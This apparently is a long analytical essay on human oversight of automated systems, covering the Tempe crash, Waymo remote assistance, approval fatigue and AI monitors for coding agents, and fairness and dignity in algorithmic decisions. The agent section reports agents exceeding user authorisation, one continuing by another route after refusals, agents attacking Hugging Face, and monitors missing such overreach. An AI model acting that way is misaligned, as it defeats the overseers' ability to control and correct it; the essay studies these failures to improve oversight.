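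An overseer who spots the danger in time may still lack the authority to stop it, or have personal reasons not to. Suppose a missed danger is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop for patients, but only 20 times as bad for the career of the doctor overseeing the system, because her managers complain about every delay and rarely trace a death back to her. If she follows her own interests, her threshold for stopping a plan is 1 in 21, or nearly 5 per cent, so she will let through plans that have a 3 per cent chance of killing someone.

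### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo being tested by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated system was driving the car, with an operator behind the wheel. Uber required the operator to watch the road, keep her hands near the steering wheel and her foot near the brake, and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

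| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent; holds back braking for one second without an alert | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up at the road |
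| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. She had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the system gave the operator almost no help. It kept reclassifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movements each time, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

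Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason (C in the threshold). It relied on the operator to prevent a crash (L), but the first alert came a fifth of a second before the impact, and the car needed about two seconds to stop.

The car had another safeguard, Volvo's standard emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had switched it off because Volvo and Uber thought it might interfere with Uber's system. In a simulation by Volvo, it would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 versions of the simulation and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, reproduced the crash on a test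 track and found that a standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot.

The crash is imperfect evidence that vigilance has limits, because the operator chose to stream a video. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause but called it a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little, usually because it rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators but seldom reviewed the footage, and five months before the crash it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Blaming only her would leave these conditions unchanged for the next operator.

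When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. If the operator looked away for several seconds, new cameras alerted her and a supervisor. Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and phased out the one-second delay. Only these last two changes would have helped if the operator had still looked away.

### Remote help for driverless taxis

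Overseers of driverless taxis work remotely. Waymo, which runs such taxis in several US cities, has staff who advise its cars when the software cannot resolve a situation. Eschaton's *Word Games* (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the staff "provide guidance" and do not drive the vehicles.

This arrangement solves part of the timing problem. A car that can stop before requesting help is already in a fairly safe state, and the assistant has time to think. But on 12 January 2026 this was not enough. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), which covers the NTSB's preliminary findings, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car's software sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?"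 The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

Nobody was hurt, and five other vehicles also passed the bus. But the car had been right to stop, and it broke the law because a person gave it the wrong answer. The software had already detected the possible danger and sent a question about it, so the failure lay in the person's understanding of the situation. The incident shows that a system can request help in time and still get a wrong answer, though one case cannot show how often remote assistants make such mistakes.

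Eleven days later, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road near her school in Santa Monica, California, leaving her with minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's account that the car detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo claims, based on its own model, that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A remote assistant phoned the emergency services after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb. No remote assistant could have prevented the collision, because there was no time to send a question and wait for the answer.

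Remote assistants also see one situation at a time, so they may not notice that the same error keeps happening. In Austin, the school district found the pattern using cameras on its buses, which had recorded 23 illegal passes by late January. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, but the problem seems to have continued. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator began examining whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix.

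### When automation can overrule the pilot

If people sometimes make a safe system dangerous, limiting what they can do may be safer. Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed about this for decades. Laux describes how some chose "soft" automation, which pilots can override, while others chose "hard" automation, which can override pilots to prevent human error. He also notes that aviation has increasingly replaced manual control with automation to improve safety.

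The case for hard automation is strongest when engineers can specify the danger in advance and the response has to be fast. For example, if a manoeuvre would almost always cause a crash, and pilots attempt it far more often through confusion than for a good reason, blocking it will prevent more deaths than it causes, even though a pilot may one day need it.

The case against is that the automation may be wrong about the situation. If a faulty sensor indicates that an aircraft is climbing too steeply, a pilot who can see that it isn't needs some way to overrule the system. Soft automation lets her do this, but it also lets her overrule the system when it is right. The choice depends on whether the automation or the pilot is wrong more often and how much damage each mistake does, so it may differ between functions of the same aircraft.

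A middle course is to let the person act first and have the automation step in only if she does not. Volvo's emergency braking, for example, warns the driver, leaves her a moment to brake or steer, and brakes for her if she does neither. She keeps control of ordinary driving, but safety does not depend on her reacting within the last second.

### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, create the same problem for office workers and programmers. A coding agent can delete files, change a live database or publish private code. The usual safeguard is a permission request, in which the agent pauses before an action until a person approves or refuses it. In principle, this solves the timing problem.

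In practice, people approve nearly every permission request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 per cent of requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Most requests are probably for harmless commands, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. But other evidence suggests that many of them barely read the requests. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they were willing to refuse a proposal that they had stopped to consider.

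Anthropic also commissioned a direct test, in which an outside company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in showing that its automated alternative was better. Even so, a refusal rate this low would make permission requests a very weak safeguard.

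Researchers call the decline over a session "approval fatigue". People who face many requests gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may come from habit, tiredness or a wish to keep moving rather than from growing trust. Some developers want agents to learn from past approvals which actions to stop asking about, but such an agent might stop asking about actions that its user approved only because they were tired.

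Many requests are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. The way users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script may look routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Because these reports cover only cases that went wrong, they do not show how much damage users prevented by refusing requests.

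An agent can therefore make oversight safer by asking about fewer actions. Suppose a programmer catches 17 per cent of dangerous actions in her first 50 requests and 5 per cent after that. If the agent asks her about all 200 of its actions, and the dangerous ones are evenly spread, she catches 8 per cent of them. If it asks about only the 40 riskiest, and these include 90 per cent of the dangerous ones, she catches about 15 per cent, though she still misses most of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by modelling reviewers who tire, but it did not test the model on people.

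Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users tend to approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often when something looks wrong. This may be a better use of their attention than clicking through requests, but it also makes them the kind of monitor Bainbridge worried about, waiting for a rare failure in a system that usually works. They have to interrupt before the damage occurs, whereas a permission request holds the action until they answer.

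An agent may also carry on after an overseer refuses a request. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still within the limit. Overseers therefore need to be able to stop the agent itself as well as individual actions.

Sometimes nobody sees the danger until it is over. AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

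### Monitors that call a human

Software could watch the agent for rare failures instead of people, since it does not get bored, and call a person when something looks wrong. Bainbridge recommended much the same for industrial plants in 1983, proposing automatic alarms and, if necessary, "alarms on alarms".

Claude Code's auto mode applies this idea to agents. A separate AI model checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks any that seem dangerous. The agent then usually looks for a safer way to do the task or asks the user. If the model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to start approving actions again.

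A tired person who checks everything adds very little to a good monitor. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 per cent, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5 per cent, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

Anthropic found a similar difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

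In Anthropic's tests from March, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, but it missed 17 per cent of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the action as risky but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

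This suggests that people still have a role in clarifying what they meant. A monitor can only infer what an agent's user meant, so asking her is worthwhile when the inference is uncertain and a mistake would be serious. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It also says that auto mode may be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

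People also have to decide what the monitor should stop. They must judge how bad leaking a customer's data would be compared with holding up an engineer for ten minutes, which the monitor cannot work out by observing the agent. Users may find it hard to decide this in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites an analysis of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents, in which Michael and Roesner found that users often had to choose between approving actions repeatedly and relying on an automated review they could not inspect. A rule that made sense when the user wrote it may also not fit a later situation.

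Finally, somebody has to check that the monitor works. Bainbridge asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working, and pointed out that people will not watch it closely if it has worked well for a long time. Planting dangerous commands, as Anthropic did in its experiment, is a better way to test the monitor than asking someone to watch it. The tests need to include new kinds of danger, since a monitor may catch the ones its designers already know about but miss others.

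When a monitor does call a person, she has not been following the task. She needs to know what the agent was trying to do, why the monitor blocked it and what will happen if she approves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, suggests that requests should preview an action's effects. It also proposes letting low-risk actions proceed, asking about risky ones, banning some altogether and having agents save checkpoints so that developers can undo mistakes. The study offers these as ideas to test, but the case for checkpoints is strong because they give people more time. A programmer who can restore a deleted file the next day does not have to spot the danger before the agent deletes it. Checkpoints do not help with actions that cannot be undone, such as publishing a password.

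### What a safety overseer needs

A safety overseer has to act on much weaker evidence than someone whose only goal is accuracy. If a missed danger could kill someone, she should often stop a system even when she thinks it is probably working properly. So she needs to know which failures would be serious or irreversible, what their early signs look like, and how much harm stopping the system might cause. She can tolerate many harmless errors and should save her attention for the few dangerous ones.

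She also needs enough time to notice a failure and bring the system to a safe state. The organisation can measure how long she takes by staging a failure without warning, in a simulator if necessary. A test she expects would reveal little about how she will do on an ordinary day. The test should come late in an uneventful shift, when her attention is likely to be worst.

An overseer must have the authority to stop the system without first persuading a manager. The EU AI Act calls for a way to interrupt high-risk systems, but a stop button is of little use to an overseer who fears losing her job if she presses it. Most justified stops will turn out to have been unnecessary, so her employer should judge them by what she knew at the time. If a system needs many stops, the employer should also find out why, because each false alarm makes it harder to take the next one seriously.

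An overseer's skill and courage cannot prevent harm that arrives faster than a person can react. Uber's operator could have prevented the Tempe crash by watching the road, but nobody could have reacted in time to an alert 0.2 seconds before impact. If a system can fail that quickly and without earlier signs, its safety has to come from automatic protection or from limits on where and how people use it. Where neither is good enough, developers should follow Bainbridge's advice for industrial plants and not build the system if the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

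## Fairness: whether overseers catch discriminatory decisions

A doctor can recognise a fatal dose from a single plan, because it is dangerous whatever DocBot prescribed for anyone else, but she may not be able to recognise discrimination this way. Suppose DocBot refers 50 per cent of men with chest pain to a heart specialist but only 40 per cent of women. If the doctor reviews the plan of a woman whom DocBot sent home with mild pain and normal test results, she will probably find it reasonable. DocBot also sent half the men home, often for the same reasons. Any unfairness shows up only when someone compares hundreds of plans, most of which the doctor never sees.

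### Why the pattern is hard to see

To tell a real gap from chance, the doctor needs enough cases. Statisticians commonly accept a 5 per cent risk of announcing a gap where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the power). If the true referral rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of patients she needs in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

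The normal distribution gives the values 1.96 and 0.84 for the chosen significance and power. With rates of 50 and 40 per cent, n is about 385, so she needs about 770 patients in all.

A doctor who reviews 40 plans, half of them for women, can expect DocBot to refer ten of the men and eight of the women. A statistical test on her 40 cases would detect this ten-point gap only about one time in ten. In nearly a third of such batches, DocBot would refer at least as many women as men. At 40 plans a month, she would need 19 months to collect enough cases, and the hospital might have updated DocBot by then. A five-point gap would require roughly four times as many patients. If only a tenth of patients belonged to the disadvantaged group, she would need about 2,100 patients to detect a ten-point gap.

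COMPAS is a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer, Northpointe, would not reveal how the tool weighs a defendant's answers, so outsiders could assess its bias only through its results (*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In the best-known investigation of a discriminatory algorithm, the news organisation ProPublica therefore obtained the scores of about 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants (Green and Chen, *Disparate Interactions*, 2019).

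Some disparities also take time to appear. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) reanalysed COMPAS data and at first found no racial disparity in reoffending among defendants in the same risk group. In the low-risk group, a disparity became detectable after about nine months, so a check that ended at six months would have missed it. The paper suggests that housing, jobs and social support may be responsible, and a judge would not learn about these from the score.

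Even an overseer who knows about a pattern may be unable to correct it case by case. If DocBot should have referred ten more women in every hundred, the overseer still has to work out which ten. Sometimes a single case is enough to identify discrimination, for example if DocBot's explanation gives a patient's sex as a reason to send her home when it has no medical relevance. But a system can produce the same gap without using sex directly, if it relies on something that differs between men and women.

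### Which standard of fairness

The gap in referrals may not be unfair. If 50 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women needed a specialist, a perfect system would refer them at those rates. Whether DocBot discriminates depends on what the hospital thinks should be equal for men and women.

Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, distinguish individual fairness, under which people with the same attributes receive similar predictions, from group fairness, under which groups receive proportionally similar outcomes. Group fairness has several versions, which can conflict. Suppose a court uses a risk tool on two groups of 1,000 defendants, and 500 people in group A and 300 in group B will reoffend.

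| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Defendants the tool flags as high-risk | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged defendants who reoffend | 300 (60% of those flagged) | 180 (60% of those flagged) |
| Share of reoffenders whom the tool flags | 60% | 60% |
| Flagged defendants who do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags | 40% | 17% |

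A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool finds the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet among people who would not reoffend, those in group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as those in group B. Because the groups reoffend at different rates, a tool that makes mistakes cannot equalise all three measures. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) and Chouldechova (2017) proved more general results of this kind.

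A judge might notice the difference and start ignoring some of the flags in group A. She is correcting the system if fairness means that innocent people in both groups should face the same risk of a false flag, but she is introducing a bias if it means treating defendants with the same evidence of risk alike. No one can count her correct and wrongful overrides, as the accuracy calculation requires, until someone chooses between these standards. Laux calls this problem indeterminacy.

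The data may not show an overseer whether a decision is discriminatory either. Risk tools learn from arrests, and the chance that a crime leads to an arrest can vary with a person's race. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (2023) found a gap of 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points between the risk scores of Black and white people with similar arrest records. The gap was 4.5 to 11 points when the comparison included estimates of crimes the police never recorded. An overseer who compares a score with the arrest record would see the smaller gap.

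Some critics also reject the idea that fairness means applying the same procedure to everyone. *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) argues that "fair" algorithms can reinforce discrimination, and that reform should address social structures as well as individual predictions. An overseer cannot resolve such a dispute alone, and the EU AI Act does not resolve it either. Corrêa and colleagues counted five mentions of fairness in the Act but found no definition in its binding text. An organisation that wants its overseers to uphold fairness therefore has to define it for them.

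### How people respond to risk scores

Even if a standard is chosen, there is little direct evidence on whether people apply it evenly. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study hiring, say few empirical studies have compared the fairness of people, AI and the two together.

In one of the early experiments, Green and Chen built a risk tool from the records of 47,141 American defendants whom courts had released before trial. Nearly 30 per cent of these defendants had failed to appear in court or been arrested again. The tool used age, type of offence and criminal history, but not race or sex, and was about as accurate as tools that courts use. In June 2018, 554 people recruited online each read profiles of 25 defendants and estimated the chance that each defendant would break the terms of release. The profiles included race and sex because real judges would know them. Green and Chen randomly chose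 which participants also saw the tool's score, and paid participants more for accurate estimates.

The researchers measured the tool's influence by comparing the estimates of people who saw its score with those of people who did not. If people who did not see the score put a defendant's risk at 30 per cent, and people who saw a score of 50 per cent put it at 40 per cent, the score had moved estimates halfway. When the score raised people's estimates, its influence was 25.9 per cent stronger for Black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4 per cent more likely to estimate a higher risk than the score if the defendant was Black. So both following the tool and departing from it worked against Black defendants, even though the tool did not use race.

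The participants' estimates were less accurate than the tool's, even when they could see its score. They could not tell how well they were doing, and the more confident ones tended to do worse. Their opinions of the tool's fairness were unrelated to how fair it actually was. The experiment shows that race can still affect a decision after it has been removed from the algorithm. However, the participants were members of the public who spent a median of 12 minutes on the task, so the experiment does not show that judges behave the same way.

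The NeurIPS talk *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, which covers this experiment and a similar one on lending, also reports that people became more risk-averse when they saw risk scores. This might also lead to unequal treatment, because if one group has higher scores on average, a general shift towards caution will hurt more of its members.

### Hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany

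*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, so the researchers could pay the professionals according to how well their choices turned out.

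About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The screen also showed a separate grade for each applicant's gender and nationality, so these overseers did not have to infer the bias from hundreds of cases.

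The professionals were no more likely to reject advice from the generic AI, which discriminated, than from the fair one. In both groups they chose the applicant the AI most strongly recommended only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But even this weak influence changed the outcome. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women, who had about a 54 per cent chance of being chosen over an otherwise similar man. With the fair AI this advantage disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a bias against women. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italians, so the professionals evidently did not filter out its discrimination even though they ignored most of its advice.

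The professionals' own preferences also affected the result. Before the experiment, only 17 per cent of them rated gender as irrelevant to their choice. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians preferred Italians. These preferences influenced choices about equally whether people had the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. But because the influence was about equal, people may simply have gone on choosing as they would have without the AI. Either way, the fair AI reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias.

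Discriminating also appeared to improve the performance of those hired. If human resources staff had followed the generic AI, the people they hired would have completed 65 sums on average, compared with 61 for the fair AI and 60 for the applicants whom users of either AI actually chose. The researchers did not test the AIs on separate data, so these figures may overstate how well the generic one performs. But a reward based only on performance gives overseers no reason to reject discrimination that improves it. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

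Making twelve choices on a simplified screen is different from working with a real system for months. Over time, people might learn to recognise a system's bias, or they might stop noticing it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 studies of randomised trials addressed how people adapt to an algorithm, so most of the existing research does not show which outcome is more likely.

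### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, or "screen in". An algorithm gives them a risk score based on public records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020), a field study of the hotline, found that staff overruled many of the wrong scores produced by a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow wrong scores than correct ones, even when an override required a supervisor's approval.

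Catching wrong scores does not by itself make decisions fairer, since staff could correct errors more often for one group than for another. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions by race. After the county introduced the tool, staff screened in slightly fewer Black children and slightly more white children. Among reports that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, screen-in rates rose for both groups, but slightly more for white children. These are before-and-after comparisons, so another change at the same time might explain the differences.

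Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared four years of decisions by a county's child welfare staff with those the algorithm would have made alone. The algorithm would have produced a 20 per cent disparity between the rates for Black and white children, whereas the staff's decisions produced one of 9 per cent. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they knew the algorithm got wrong.

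The 20 per cent figure comes from a simulation, because the county never ran the tool without human oversight. A narrower gap is fairer only by some standards. An investigation can protect a child, but it can also frighten an innocent family. Reducing the gap spared families unjustified investigations if Black children's higher scores reflected more contact with public agencies, but some children may have lost protection if the scores reflected greater danger. Cheng and colleagues' result shows that overseers can counteract a disparity, which the Joint Research Centre's professionals did not do, but it does not show that every child received the right decision.

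### Judges who depart from risk scores

Judges have at least as much authority as hotline staff, but there is less evidence that their discretion narrows racial gaps. In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores in every pretrial release decision. The tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 per cent of defendants, but the rate at which judges granted it rose only to 35 per cent before drifting back. Green and Chen cite an analysis that found no effect on racial disparities. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the recommended leniency for a Black defendant at moderate risk than for a similar white one. Both findings can be true, since judges who already treated the groups unequally could continue to do so through their overrides.

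Florida uses a points formula to set punishments. According to research that Green and Chen cite, white judges there gave Black defendants harsher sentences than they gave white defendants who had committed the same crime and received the same score. The formula is much simpler than an AI system, but in both cases the person who reads the scores can treat two people with the same score differently.

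Differences in what overseers know may explain some of the contrast with Allegheny. Hotline staff know what the caller alleged, which the algorithm does not use, so they can weigh a specific allegation against its score. A judge also learns things about a defendant that the tool leaves out, but many of these, such as how remorseful he seems, are easily influenced by stereotypes. In Green and Chen's experiment, the only information participants had beyond what the tool used was the defendant's race and sex, so it mostly gave them a way to introduce bias.

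Training matters if it covers the specific tool. Allegheny staff had worked with the algorithm long enough to learn some of its limits. Most of the Joint Research Centre's participants were experienced professionals, but they were new to the AI and received no feedback on their choices. Their general hiring experience did not teach them when to reject its advice.

Authority explains less, because people in all these settings could depart from the score. Hotline staff sometimes needed a supervisor's approval, and having to justify their decisions may have discouraged arbitrary overrides. Incentives may matter more. Judges may face public criticism if a defendant they release commits a crime, but they are unlikely to hear about defendants they jailed needlessly. This encourages judges to be cautious, and those who associate one race with danger will be more cautious with defendants of that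 race. Hotline staff, at least in principle, face pressure in both directions, because they can harm families by investigating too much or too little. None of these studies varied information, training, authority and incentives separately, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

### What fairness requires of reviewers and auditors

A doctor who reviews individual plans can catch unfairness that is visible in one case, such as when DocBot has used an irrelevant characteristic or missed a fact that explains a patient's unusual record. She needs to know which characteristics the hospital considers irrelevant and have time to look beyond the score. She should also be able to give a reason for each override other than the patient's group. She can test her decision by asking whether it would be the same for a patient from another group with the same medically relevant facts.

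Hiding characteristics that should not affect the decision may help. If Green and Chen's participants had not known each defendant's race, they could not have responded to it directly. But names and addresses can reveal race, and some characteristics are relevant to some decisions but not others. For example, a doctor assessing chest pain needs to know the patient's sex.

An auditor who looks for patterns has to see which group each person belongs to, information a reviewer may be better off without. The reviewer is a first-degree overseer, as defined earlier, and the auditor is usually a second-degree one. Laux points out that they need different skills. A doctor overseeing a medical system has to be competent in medicine and in using the system, while an auditor of the same system may need advanced statistical training more than a full medical education. The auditor should know, for instance,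 that testing 20 groups at 5 per cent significance will produce one false alarm on average even if the system treats them all alike.

The auditor must examine final decisions as well as the system's recommendations, because people can make biased decisions even when the recommendations are fair. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the outcomes of people and AI together and giving users a way to justify their overrides. A sample of 40 decisions reveals as little about a doctor's bias as about DocBot's. An auditor may have to combine the records of many doctors, but this can hide one doctor's discrimination if the others do not discriminate.

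When the auditor finds an unfair pattern, the remedy is usually to change the system or its rules. She might have the developers retrain DocBot or adjust its threshold for referral, which requires authority that a doctor reviewing plans rarely has. A patient's right to ask for a human review cannot replace these audits, because the patient complains about one decision and does not know how DocBot treated everyone else.

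By the time an audit of live decisions has enough cases, DocBot may have sent hundreds of women home. The hospital can reduce this harm by running DocBot on several thousand old records before any doctor uses it. That test would reveal gaps in DocBot's recommendations but not how doctors will respond to those recommendations, so the hospital still has to audit live decisions.

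## Dignity and accountability: a person who listens and answers for the decision

Suppose the hospital's audits show that DocBot refers men and women to specialists fairly. A woman it sends home may still complain that nobody asked about her symptoms, explained why she could not see a specialist, or would take responsibility if she had a heart attack. She does not have to claim that the decision was wrong, because her complaint is about how the hospital made it.

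### Values in how a decision is made

She may want the hospital to treat her as an individual, considering her own circumstances as well as the records of similar patients. In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) imagine a system that estimates a treatment's risk on the assumption that doctors can give a blood transfusion. If a patient is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, the estimate does not apply to him, and a doctor who knows about the refusal can adjust it.

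This patient also has an interest in controlling his own life. Refusing a transfusion is his choice, and a plan that ignores his refusal takes that choice away. Some legal scholars worry more broadly that an organisation that judges people by their data defines who they are as well as deciding what happens to them. Someone a computer has classed as a fraudster or a bad risk needs a chance to dispute that description.

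She can do that only if somebody hears her. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. With no human involved, the system sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not check, charged them with fraud and, if they did not reply, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93 per cent of these automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a person had reviewed the case.

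People also want reasons. Someone who knows why an employer fired her or a board refused her parole can decide whether to accept the decision and, if not, how to contest it. Finally, people want someone to hold responsible, who must explain and correct a bad decision and cannot simply blame the computer.

Failures of process often come with wrong results, as they did in Michigan. Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme for claiming back welfare payments, disregarded recipients' dignity and issued false debts indiscriminately, according to Amnesty International Australia's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights*. Such cases make it hard to tell how much the process matters in itself, since most of the outrage may be about the false debts.

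### Keeping a human who adds no accuracy

Suppose two hospitals correctly refuse the same operation to two patients with the same condition. One patient gets an automatic letter. The other meets a doctor who listens to her, considers whether anything she has said changes the case, explains why it does not, and takes responsibility for the refusal. Both decisions are equally accurate and safe. If the meeting gave the second patient something the hospital owed her, a human overseer can be worth having even when there is no error to correct.

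Crootof and colleagues apply this reasoning to criminal courts. They think dignity and justification might favour keeping judges central to sentencing even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better than a judge, which they regard as "an immense if". They do not think this holds everywhere. Dignity gives no reason to have a person decide whether to shoot down an incoming missile, and software that predicts which sewers need repair raises few questions of dignity.

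But a hearing that could never change the result would be a pretence. The doctor therefore needs the power to override DocBot, and she may use it wrongly. The risk is small if she overrides mainly when a patient tells her something DocBot did not know, but larger if she gives way to whoever argues best, which would also be unfair to patients who are shy or speak the language poorly. Crootof and colleagues likewise warn that adjusting every decision to the individual would sacrifice the fairness of treating similar cases alike.

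### The hurried official and the considerate machine

Crootof and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument from dignity. In the strong version, a decision is more humane simply because a human makes it. In the weak version, it is more humane because of what the human does, such as considering the affected person's circumstances or letting that person contest the result.

The strong version is less convincing when officials have little time. An official who gets through 80 files in an eight-hour day spends six minutes on each and may never speak to anyone she decides about. It is hard to see how her signature shows respect for people whose files she has barely read, and it may even insult them by implying that someone has considered them.

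This objection doesn't refute the weak version, under which a signature was never enough, but doing the job properly takes a lot of time. If DocBot makes 10,000 decisions a year and a doctor spends half an hour discussing each with the patient, that takes 5,000 hours, or roughly the working time of three doctors. The hospital could instead offer a discussion only to the 1,000 patients who are refused something they wanted. If half of them accept, the discussions take 250 hours. For most hospitals, this is probably a better use of a doctor's time than signing every plan.

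A second objection is that automated decisions might be more respectful than human ones. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky, whom Crootof and colleagues cite, calls the idea that automated decisions violate dignity "neo-Luddite" and "anachronistic". He suggests that people's dignity is better protected by assurances that the process is precise, effective and free of discrimination. A wrong decision can be degrading, for example if it leaves a parent unable to pay the rent. A correct automated decision, given the same day with clear reasons, may well be better for her dignity than waiting months for a prejudiced official to decide.

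This is a serious problem for the weak version, because if people matter only for what they do, a machine that does the same things should be just as good. A chatbot could record what a patient says at any hour and answer her questions for as long as she liked. Its explanation might not describe how DocBot reached its decision, but people's explanations of their own decisions can also be rationalisations.

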